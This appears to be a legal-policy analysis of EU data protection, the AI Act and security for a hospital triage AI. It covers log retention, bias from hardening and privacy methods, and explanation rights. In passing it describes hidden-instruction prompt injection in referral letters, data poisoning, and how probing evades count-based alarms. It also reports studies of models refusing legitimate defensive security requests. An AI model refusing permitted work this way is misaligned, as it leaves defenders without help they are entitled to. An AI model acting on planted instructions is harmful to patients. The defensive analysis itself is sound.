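Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help providers monitor the product after sale, and help deployers monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for triage.

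Article 5 of the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) limits how much personal data about users can be recorded.

| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identifying risks, monitoring after sale, monitoring in use | Specified in advance, with no incompatible reuse (purpose limitation) |
| Content | Events relevant to those purposes | Only the personal data the purpose needs (data minimisation) |
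| Period | Appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months | No longer than the purpose needs (storage limitation) |

The two laws conflict less than they appear to in the table, because the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs but mostly doesn't specify what they must contain. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, have a list of required entries, which includes the time of each use, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For triage, a log could contain the time, the model version, a code for the patient, the urgency level, and whether the nurse changed it. Article 12 does not require the log to include what the patient said.

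The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, in particular data protection law. It seems better to treat six months as the legislator's judgement of how long logs serve their purpose than to treat the GDPR's general storage rule as such an exception. Otherwise a hospital might argue that it may delete logs after a month, which would leave little of the minimum. The GDPR would still apply strictly to the content of the logs and to any longer storage. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in a database by the research group ETO, confirms that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR, so a provider cannot cite the logging duty as permission to record everything.

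Patients also keep their rights over the logs. According to *EU Digital Laws*, a guide to overlaps between EU rules, personal data in AI Act logs may make those rights harder to exercise. A hospital that receives a request for access has to find one patient's entries among thousands of coded ones and understand them. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, the provider must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised joint guidelines with the Commission on the AI Act and the GDPR during 2026.

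### When security is a legitimate interest

Any record beyond the legal minimum needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. Companies usually rely on legitimate interests, which allow processing without consent if it passes a three-step test. Network and information security counts as such an interest under recital 49, but only to the extent "strictly necessary and proportionate". The recital lists public authorities, incident response teams, communications providers and security firms. The triage company is none of these, but it can still claim the interest because the GDPR has no closed list.

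The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation version, explains the steps for assessing legitimate interests. Suppose the company wants to record queries from all its hospitals to detect probing.

1. *A legitimate interest.* The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and present. "Improving security" is too vague, but "detecting accounts that probe the model for training records" would do.
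2. *Necessity.* No less intrusive method may work just as well. If a count of near-identical queries reveals the probing, the company may not store their text.
3. *Balance.* The company weighs its interest against the patients' rights, considering the type of data, what people reasonably expect, and the safeguards. Patients expect a hospital to protect its computers. They don't expect a software company to keep an account of their overdose for two years.

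The EDPB adds that security cannot justify excessive processing. It repeats an older warning that firewalls and spam filters may lead to large-scale inspection of what people write, which can strongly affect how security is balanced against people's rights. A filter that reads every referral letter is similar, and it intrudes much less if it discards harmless letters at once than if it stores them all for later analysis.

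Legitimate interests have two limits that matter in health care. Public authorities can't rely on them for their official tasks, so a public hospital would need another basis, such as a legal duty under the national law that implements NIS2. Processing health data also requires a separate exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers providing care and certain public health purposes but not a company's legitimate interests. The company can handle health data on the hospital's behalf, but its own security interest doesn't entitle it to build a private archive of patients' complaints.

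Recital 49 also fits some kinds of monitoring better than others. It covers attacks on the integrity of a service, such as a letter with hidden instructions. A person who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon leaves the system intact, so a provider that records such requests must rely on a different interest, such as preventing abuse. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a case in which a data protection authority accepted that interest in principle for an online clothing marketplace that had secretly made some users' posts less visible.

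### Does the case law on bulk retention apply to companies?

The Court of Justice has set its strictest limits on mass recording in cases about states. After it struck down the EU's data retention directive in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it held in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) that national laws may not require general and indiscriminate retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Such data can reveal a person's habits and contacts, and most of the people affected have no link to any crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security. It also allowed targeted retention, and orders to preserve specific data once a suspicion arises.

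These judgments don't bind the triage company directly, because they concern laws that force communications providers to keep data. The company decides for itself what to record, and the GDPR governs that decision. A website operator, for example, may have good reason to keep visitors' internet addresses for a while. *Breyer* (2016) concerned German federal websites that stored addresses to defend against attacks. The Court held that national law could not rule out such an interest without weighing it against visitors' rights and interests.

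But the Court also reviews how long private companies keep data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that the agency could not keep information about people's release from their debts for three years when the public register deleted it after six months. The Court relied on the same Charter rights to private life and data protection. A company should therefore expect a court to ask why it records everyone and whether it could preserve only suspicious cases. Logs of AI prompts raise a greater concern than the data in the state cases because they contain what people wrote, not just data about their communications.

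Companies also can't rely on the state's reasons for recording users. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court found that preventing and prosecuting crime is in principle not a legitimate interest of a commercial company. According to the EDPB, a company that has been attacked may give the attacker's IP address to the police if this is necessary and balanced in the particular case. But it may not systematically collect data on all users to give to the police later, unless a specific law requires it.

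### What large AI providers keep

Anthropic and OpenAI promise to delete ordinary data fairly quickly, with exceptions for security and legal duties. The figures for deleted Anthropic chats come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data* as it stood in October 2025.

| Provider | Data | Stated period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats that a user deletes | Removed from storage within 30 days |
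| Anthropic | Chats that automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic | Feedback that users submit | 5 years |
| OpenAI | Deleted ChatGPT conversations | Removed within 30 days, unless the law requires longer |
| OpenAI | Business customers' queries through its programming interface | Removed from logs after 30 days, with the same exception |
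| OpenAI | The same queries under "Zero Data Retention" | Not kept after processing |

Anthropic also applies the two-year and seven-year periods to business customers. This retention resembles the targeted preservation that the Court prefers, because most chats are never flagged. How well targeted it is depends on the classifier that flags chats. Suppose the triage company's filter catches 40 of 50 malicious letters a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of 40,000 ordinary ones. It would then hold 440 letters, only about 9 per cent of them from attackers. A two-year hold would mostly affect innocent patients unless a person checked the flagged letters soon and released the harmless ones.

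Keeping scores longer than chats also makes the scores harder to dispute. If a provider deletes a chat after two years but keeps its score for seven, a user who disputes the score in year four can't point to what the chat said. A provider that keeps scores to track repeat offenders should at least record whether a person confirmed each one.

The exception for legal duties also matters in practice. In 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also allows deleted files to be kept longer when "security" obligations require it, but this wording gives users little idea of when that might happen.

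#### Who may read the conversations?

Staff access to users' content depends on the contract. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company's personnel cannot review their prompts and answers. OpenAI's developer documentation describes another option that keeps customers' content out of abuse-monitoring logs, except for images and files in rare cases. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to analyse flagged conversations and train models for its safety team on them. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* says the company separates feedback from the user's email address or other ID before using it.

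OpenAI acknowledges that the safety systems it had used with zero data retention could miss some serious risks, because they judged each interaction separately and some risks become visible only across several. In August 2026 it previewed "Private Safety Processing", which it says strengthens safeguards across interactions and remains compatible with zero retention. If such methods work, they weaken the argument that defenders need a readable archive of users' interactions.

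If the triage company rents its language model, it has to check these terms. Under the standard terms, patients' letters could stay in the publisher's logs for a month, even if the hospital's own system deleted them immediately.

### Identity checks for sensitive capabilities

A provider can also check a customer's identity before allowing access to a dangerous capability, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring some business customers to show a government ID before using certain models. Such checks make it harder for one attacker to pose as many customers. But they also attach a real name to everything the customer later types, so a stolen log does more damage.

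The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), in the version adopted in September 2026, covers the related problem of age checks on online platforms. The EDPB wants platforms to avoid methods that unambiguously identify their users, and not to permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of the child protection rule alone. The analogy is limited because a platform checking age needs to know only one fact about a user, whereas an AI provider may need to recognise a banned customer who comes back. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, for example, the company removes a phone number 30 days after a user deletes an account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation.

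A provider can often check customers' identities without keeping their names in its own logs. An outside service could examine a customer's ID, send the provider only a code confirming that the customer is verified, and reveal the name only if an investigation required it. Identifying an attacker would take longer, because the provider would have to contact the service first.

In triage, the company needs to verify the hospital but not each nurse. The hospital already knows its staff and can give each a code. It could ask for a second proof of identity, such as a staff card, before anyone exports records or changes a training label, but not for ordinary ranking, because a nurse with a queue of patients shouldn't have to prove her identity forty times a shift.

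### Keeping training data for later investigation

An archive of training data raises harder questions than a log, because the company may not discover poisoning for years. It wants to keep every version of the training set so that it can find the false records and retrain without them. But patients may ask it to erase their data in the meantime, and the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR has no general exception for security. Its exceptions cover matters such as legal duties, public health and legal claims.

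The result depends partly on the company's legal basis for holding the data. If it relies on legitimate interests, a patient can object on grounds relating to his or her situation. The company must then stop processing the data unless it shows "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the patient's. While it checks, the patient can require it to store the record without otherwise using it. A concrete suspicion that somebody poisoned a particular batch would probably be compelling, at least for that batch, but the possibility of a future attack is a much weaker ground.

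Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, states that organisations may not store data as a precaution for unspecified future purposes and must erase data on their own initiative when the purpose ends. Investigating poisoning is a specific purpose, even if nobody knows whether an attack will happen, and it lasts as long as somebody uses a model trained on the data. A company can therefore defend keeping an archive for that long, but not forever "in case it is useful".

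Honouring erasure requests need not deprive an investigator of much evidence. Suppose the archive has 200,000 records, 300 of them false, and 1 per cent of patients obtain erasure. If these patients are spread evenly across the true and false records, about three false records disappear, and the remaining 297 should be enough to reveal the pattern. An attacker could try to use erasure to destroy evidence, but the exception for legal claims would help a company that had already begun an investigation.

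The company could also archive less by keeping, for each record, only the label it used in training, a code that refers to the hospital's medical file, and a hash. Investigators could compare the label with the file, which national law usually requires the hospital to keep for years. The method fails if the hospital deletes or loses the file, and retraining takes longer because the company must collect the text again. The hash needs a secret key, because without one, somebody who guesses a short record's contents could use the hash to confirm the guess.

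Text scraped from the web, unlike patient data, has no medical file to check it against. The consultation version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommends that developers use reliable sources, timestamp the data and validate them before training. These steps are meant to keep personal data accurate, but timestamps and known sources also help trace poisoned data. The EDPB also suggests filtering the data after collection and, where feasible, anonymising or pseudonymising them, which leaves fewer people identifiable in the stored data.

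Deleting a record from the archive does not remove it from a model already trained on it. Anthropic, for example, states that if a user turns off training, earlier chats remain in models it has already trained. A company that erases a patient's record should therefore also leave it out of the next training run and avoid accidentally restoring it from a backup.

### Less intrusive designs

Defenders can often keep much less than everything, but each method misses some attacks.

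| Design | How it works | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention with holds | The system deletes ordinary records after a few weeks and preserves flagged ones | Slow attacks that nothing flagged in time |
| Pseudonymous identifiers | A code replaces the name, and somebody else holds the key | Links between queries, if the code changes often |
| Aggregate analysis | The company keeps only counts and averages | A single successful letter |
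| Detection on the device | The hospital's own computers check the text and send out only alerts | Patterns across several hospitals |

How long a company keeps records and how often it changes account codes matter as much as the design of the recording system. Suppose an attacker submits 20 variations of one case each day, and the system raises an alarm at 500 near-identical cases from one account. If the company keeps records for 30 days, the alarm goes off on day 25. If it keeps them for 14 days, the count never exceeds 280, so the attacker can continue indefinitely. Changing the account's code every week also prevents the alarm, because no code is linked to more than 140 cases. The company could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or keep a running count for each account after it deletes the text.

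Aggregate statistics are most useful for detecting data poisoning. If the share of chest-pain patients at level 4 doubles after an update, the company can see the change without knowing who the patients were. Small groups still need care, because a count of one can identify a patient. Running detection on the device keeps letters inside the hospital, but an attacker who obtains the software can practise evading the detector.

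### A retention schedule for the triage system

Under Recital 39 of the GDPR, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, controllers should set time limits for erasing data or for reviewing it periodically. The hospital must also tell patients the retention periods, or how it sets them. The schedule below leaves out medical files, which follow national rules. Except for the six-month legal minimum, the periods are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones.

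| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original file of each referral letter, including hidden text | 30 days | Staff usually notice an odd ranking within days, and a weekly security review gets four chances to find the letter |
| Event log: time, model version, patient and staff codes, urgency level, any change by the nurse | 6 months | The AI Act's minimum, with no known need for more |
| Keys that link the codes to names | 6 months, stored separately | Without the key, nobody could trace an entry to an insider, and after the log is gone the key has no use here |
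| Flagged letters | 7 days for a first check by a person, then release or a hold | Most flags are false, so innocent patients should not wait for a long investigation |
| Letters on hold | Until the investigation and any legal claim end, with a review every 3 months | Investigators need the evidence, but a forgotten hold becomes a permanent archive |
| Company's query counts for each hospital | 90 days | Long enough to reveal slow probing, and the counts contain no patient's text |
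| Labels, references and hashes of the training data | While a model trained on them is in use, plus 6 months | The event log still shows that model's last rankings during those months |
| Monthly statistics without small groups | 5 years | They allow comparison across several versions of the model |
| Letters at the rented model's publisher | None | The hospital already has the file, so a second copy adds risk without helping its investigators |

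The weakest point in the schedule is the 30-day limit on letters. If the hospital discovers an attack in the third month, it can use the event log to find which patients the system ranked oddly, but the hidden text may already be deleted. The hospital could extend the limit to 90 days. With 40,000 patients a year and a letter for half of them, that would increase the number of letters a thief could take from about 1,600 to about 4,900. The extension would be hard to justify unless past incidents showed that the hospital regularly discovers attacks after the first month.

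## Do security measures burden other fundamental rights?

A security measure can harm people without recording or revealing anything about them. Training a medical model to resist attack may make it less accurate for some patients than for others, which affects the right to equal treatment. Filters can block lawful requests, which affects freedom of expression and information. A company may also refuse to explain a decision because the explanation would help an attacker, which makes the decision hard to challenge in court.

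### Equal treatment

#### Adversarial training and the hardest cases

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's average accuracy, but the loss is uneven. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with the same number of images in every class.

| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
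|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ships | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dogs | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cats | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The ordinary model got every attacked image wrong, so adversarial training improved accuracy on attacked images for all four classes. But cats gained 17.3 points on attacked images and lost 23.5 points on ordinary ones, while cars gained 65.7 points and lost 4.3.

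Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two groups of data, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. Suppose a triage model gives each patient a risk score. Minor injuries score around −2 with a spread of 1. Serious illnesses score around +2 with a spread of 2, because they take many forms. If both groups are equally common, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is about −0.34. It misses 12.1 per cent of serious cases and raises a false alarm for 4.8 per cent of minor ones.

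The company now trains the model to withstand changes of up to 1 in the score. An attacker could move both groups towards the middle, so the best cut-off rises to about 0.24. On ordinary patients, the model misses 18.9 per cent of serious cases, while false alarms fall to 1.3 per cent. The training has increased errors for the group that was already harder to recognise and reduced them for the easier group.

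The same researchers proposed a partial fix that gives more weight during training to mistakes on the weakest classes and trains those classes against larger changes. On CIFAR-10, one version cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7 to 69.5 per cent and its ordinary error by 7 points, but average ordinary error rose by 1.5 points. Under attack, the worst class was still about 17 points behind the average, down from 26. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reported further significant gains, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still called the fairness of such models unsatisfying.

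These experiments compare kinds of object, not groups of people, so they don't prove discrimination. They matter legally if the hard cases are more common in a protected group, for example if heart attacks look less typical in women. Under EU law, a neutral measure is indirect discrimination if it puts such a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Security is a legitimate aim, but the company would struggle to show that the measure was necessary if it had never measured the gap or tried a known method of narrowing it.

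#### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a model, has a similar effect on small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models to read handwritten digits after cutting the examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. The private model had a privacy budget of ε = 6.23.

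| Digit | Without differential privacy | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (well represented) | 99% | 98% |
| 8 (under-represented) | 97% | 77% |

Unfamiliar examples call for larger adjustments to the model. Early in ordinary training, adjustments averaged 12 in size for the rare digit, 8, and less than 3 for the others. Private training limited each example's adjustment to 1, which removed most of what the model could learn from the rare examples, and then added noise. Each batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s, too few to average the noise out. With the limit alone, accuracy on the 8s was still 93 per cent, so most of the loss appeared only when the researchers also added noise.

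The effect also appeared in data about people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and differential privacy reduced its accuracy more for the darker-skinned ones. In an analysis of tweets, it reduced accuracy more for African-American English than for standard American English. The tweet test was artificial, because the researchers had made the task learnable by adding emojis that hinted at the answer. Group size was not the only factor. In a test on wildlife photographs, the model trained with differential privacy did well on reptiles although they were fairly rare.

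The usual way to improve a model's accuracy for a small group is to show it that group's examples more often or give them more weight, but the standard privacy calculation is not valid for a model trained that way. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a modified training method to prevent the unequal loss of accuracy. A hospital that wants differential privacy should ask for accuracy figures for each group of patients, because in the digit test a 20-point loss for one group would barely have lowered the average.

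#### Filters that discard unusual records

Filters against data poisoning could harm the same groups, because many of these filters look for records that differ from the rest, as a small minority's records do. Some look for records that require unusually large adjustments to the model, as the rare 8s did.

Suppose the triage archive has 200,000 records, 300 of them false, and the company discards the most unusual 1 per cent. This removes 200 false records and 1,800 genuine ones. If half of the genuine ones come from 1,000 patients with a rare blood disorder, those patients lose 90 per cent of their records, while everyone else loses less than 0.5 per cent. With only 100 of those patients' records left to train on, the next model will learn very little about the disorder.

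The figures are invented, and the real effect depends on the filter and the archive. The company can easily check for it by counting the discarded records in each group. It can also compare a suspicious record with the hospital's medical file before deleting it, to see whether the record is false or just rare.

#### Using sensitive data to check for bias

Testing whether a security measure harms an ethnic or religious minority usually requires knowing who belongs to it. Ethnicity, religion and health are special categories of data under the GDPR, though age and sex are not. The AI Act has a rule on using special category data to test for such harm. The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote that rule as Article 4a, and its amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

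Article 4a, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The GDPR still applies, and the provider must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
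- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The amended rule also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may run such checks if the possible bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but this part of the rule doesn't require them to. According to Mondaq, the EDPB and the EDPS had asked for such a limit in their opinion on the draft, which recommended allowing these checks only where they are strictly necessary and the risk from bias is serious enough.

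The extension to deployers is useful in triage because the hospital can compare the old and the hardened model on its own patients and send the company only the error rate for each group, so no sensitive records leave the hospital. The deletion rule is less convenient because the company may harden the model again next year and need the same data for a new check. The company also can't use Article 4a to look for attackers, since the article covers only bias.

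### Expression and access to information

Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to receive and impart information. It doesn't directly oblige a private company to answer every question, so a chatbot's refusal is not in itself a violation, but a state requirement to filter may be. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for copyright infringements, partly because the filter might also block lawful material. A law that required AI providers to block dangerous requests would raise the same problem, so it matters how often they would block legitimate requests by mistake.

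The best measurements concern people who defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them. The refusal rate was 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

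| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. These figures imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so most of the 291 refusals must have had another cause. Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusal much better than a list of words did. Defenders and attackers often ask about the same things, so the models struggled to tell them apart.

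The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which users said they had authorisation and 11.6 per cent of the others. People may mention authorisation mostly when they ask for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. But when the researchers removed the statement and left the task the same, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, so the statement itself seems to have made refusal more likely. The models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers.

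The study is limited because it counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals and tested models from 2024. Complaints about newer models are common, but we can't calculate a refusal rate from them. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a security researcher at IBM who said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable would not even help read a blog post on the subject. Another specialist said that a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards, after which a weaker model took over, but he thought it reasonable to start strict and loosen the safeguards later.

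Anthropic and OpenAI both offer special access to security professionals who pass a check. This is milder than refusing everyone, but defenders may have to accept less privacy to get the information they want. A software developer complains in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that Claude stopped him while he was fixing a flaw in his own product. He writes that an exemption requires an identity document and a wait of several working days, and that applicants give up any special arrangement on data retention.

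Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use models without safeguards. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many attackers the refusals stopped, so the study can't establish whether the safeguards do more harm than good. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more careful way to decide when to refuse, in which a provider considers how much an answer contributes to an attack, the harm that attack could do, how much the answer helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and the request's technical complexity. This resembles a proportionality test. Advice on closing unused accounts would pass easily, since every hospital needs it and it gives an attacker almost nothing.

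### Secrecy, explanation and remedy

Companies have good security reasons to keep some details secret, because knowing how a model or filter works helps an attacker get past it. Even explaining a single decision can help an attacker. If the company tells a patient that the words "like an elephant on my chest" raised the ranking, anyone who hears about it can use the phrase to get a higher ranking.

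A patient who waited five hours with a stroke needs to know why, and keeping an AI system's workings secret for security may also hide a bad model. Article 47 of the EU Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court, but someone who can't find out what went wrong can make little use of it.

#### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency then sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, but refused to explain further, citing trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a trade secret.

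The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The explanation must be short and clear enough for the person to contest the result. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. Handing over a formula or an algorithm does not suffice, because most people could not understand it.

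If the company believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically exclude access because a trade secret is involved.

The Court's reasoning should also apply to security, although the case did not concern it. The Court gave trade secrets and other people's data as examples of the "rights and freedoms of others", and revealing a detail that lets attackers reach other patients' records would threaten those rights and freedoms too. A company that withholds such a detail on security grounds should therefore have to show it to the authority. EU rules on trade secrets already let courts limit access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and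 their lawyers.

Most explanations in triage would reveal little of use to an attacker. "With a pulse above 120 you would have been in level 2" is safe to tell a patient because the nurse measures the pulse. Disclosing the phrase about the elephant could help an attacker, but if the phrase decided the ranking, the company can't leave it out, because the explanation must describe what the system did. The company could ask the authority to delay disclosure until it has repaired the model, but if one honest explanation can expose the weakness, attackers could also find it by trying phrases.

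The right in this case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A hospital could argue that it doesn't apply because nurses make the final decision, though this argument is weak if they almost always accept the model's ranking. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, even if a person made the final decision.

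### When weak security violates rights

Security measures can also protect fundamental rights. In *I v Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her patient file at the hospital where she worked and was treated. The hospital's system recorded only the last five consultations of a file, and only by department, so she could not prove who had looked. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of her right to private life because the hospital had not protected her records against unauthorised access. A better access log would have recorded more about the staff, but it would have protected the patient and helped her in court.

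In *The Cybersecurity and AI Nexus in the EU Digital Acquis*, Kamara and Bassini ask whether cybersecurity is itself becoming a fundamental right, and whether the AI Act points in that direction. They argue that cybersecurity protects other rights but also matters in its own right, as when criminals lock a hospital out of its computers. They reject the idea that the right already exists in Article 6 of the Charter, which guarantees "liberty and security". In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice read that article as protection against arbitrary detention, not as a duty to prevent particular crimes.

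Kamara and Bassini compare Article 15 of the AI Act with the GDPR. The wording is similar in places, but the GDPR's principles apply to almost all processing of personal data, while Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. They consider this limit hard to reconcile with a fundamental right and say Article 15 more closely resembles product safety law. They conclude that the Act does not make cybersecurity a fundamental right.

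The conclusion is convincing because Article 15 of the AI Act gives the patient no claim of her own. The company owes its duty under a system of product supervision. The patient can complain to the authority, but she can't sue for compensation under the AI Act, as she can under the GDPR. The argument from scope is weaker, because laws often protect a recognised right in only some areas. EU legislation against age discrimination, for example, mainly covers work, although the Charter prohibits age discrimination in general terms.

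A separate right to cybersecurity would also probably achieve little. To justify a security log, a hospital can already cite the protection of other patients' rights. Under the new right, it could claim to be protecting a right even when no patient was in danger, which would make intrusive monitoring easier to defend. The new right would help most where an attack harms people without affecting their data, as when a poisoned model misclassifies chest pain. But the rights to life and equal treatment already cover that harm, and naming the specific right at stake is clearer.

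### Recording the trade-off

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses a triage system must do the assessment, but an ordinary company that uses a hiring tool need not. The requirement takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

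Suppose the triage company offers the hospital a hardened version of the X-ray model. The hospital treats 5,000 patients with fractures a year, 500 of them over 80. In its tests, the share of fractures that the model misses rises from 5 to 6 per cent overall, and from 8 to 14 per cent for patients over 80. That means 50 more missed fractures a year, 30 of them in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. The assessment could record this under the six headings of Article 27:

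| What Article 27 asks for | Entry for the hardened X-ray model |
|---|---|
| The process in which the hospital uses the system | The model marks possible fractures, and a doctor reads every image |
| Period and frequency of use | Daily, until the next version in two years |
| People affected | All patients with an X-ray, especially those over 80 |
| Specific risks of harm | The model misses 30 more fractures a year in patients over 80 and 20 in others; without hardening, someone inside the network could alter an image unnoticed |
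| Human oversight | For patients over 80, the doctor reads the image before seeing the model's marks |
| Measures if the harm occurs | Return to the old version, recall the patients, and name a person who handles complaints |

The form has no heading for the reasons behind a choice, so the hospital should add one. The hospital could explain there that it rejects the hardened version because securing the connection to its own scanners would stop most attackers. It should also state what would make it reconsider, such as a plan to accept images from patients at home. Article 27 requires an update when any of the recorded elements changes.

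The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't need the authority's approval. It may also refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that hospitals could use this as a shortcut and narrow the fundamental rights assessment to data protection. In the X-ray example, a hospital that copied a data protection assessment limited to leaks would record that hardening may expose the people in the training data, but it could leave out the 30 missed fractures.

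## What evidence shows that protective measures are good enough?

The hospital had figures for missed fractures, so it could reject the hardened X-ray model. It needs equally good evidence about security. If the triage company says its filter stops 98 per cent of malicious letters, that figure means little until the hospital knows who wrote the test letters and whether they knew how the filter worked.

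CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is meant to organise this evidence for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which deals with attackers. The draft went out for public comment in May 2026.

### The chain in prEN 18282

The draft organizes the work into linked steps, starting with the system's circumstances and ending with its documentation. The steps below come from the draft, but the triage entries are invented.

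| Step | What the triage company might record |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Hundreds of outside practices send letters, and nurses have little time to read them |
| Vulnerabilities | The model may treat text in a letter as instructions |
| Threats | A patient who wants to be seen sooner hides a sentence in white type |
| Risks | About 50 such letters a year, each of which could delay a sicker patient |
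| Measures | The system reads only visible text, and a letter can affect only its own patient's ranking |
| Testing | Testers who know the design write new letters and try to raise a patient's level |
| Acceptance criteria | At most 2% of the letters succeed, and none changes another patient's record |
| Documentation | The reasoning, the measures, the test results and the warnings for nurses |

The draft links vulnerabilities to threats and measures, so an assessor should be able to start from the white type and find the measure that addresses it. A company that bought a filter and then looked for a threat to justify it would have trouble filling in the earlier rows.

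The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws with a separate heading for each of its five functions, from prevention to control. It covers threats to generative models in one clause of about a page, without those headings, although prompt injection is probably the most likely AI-specific attack on the triage system. The draft does define both direct and indirect prompt injection, but its definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", which would not describe a hidden paragraph well.

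The draft contains both the AI Act's definition of risk and the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of cybersecurity risk, which a note links to harm to an organisation. In the step on risks, the company should use the AI Act's definition to decide which risks matter, because it covers harm to patients. The draft indirectly supports this because its results feed into the system's overall risk management rather than a separate process.

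### "Objective criteria" and justified alternatives

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for numerical thresholds that would suit hiring tools, X-ray models and triage systems, such as a maximum success rate for hidden instructions.

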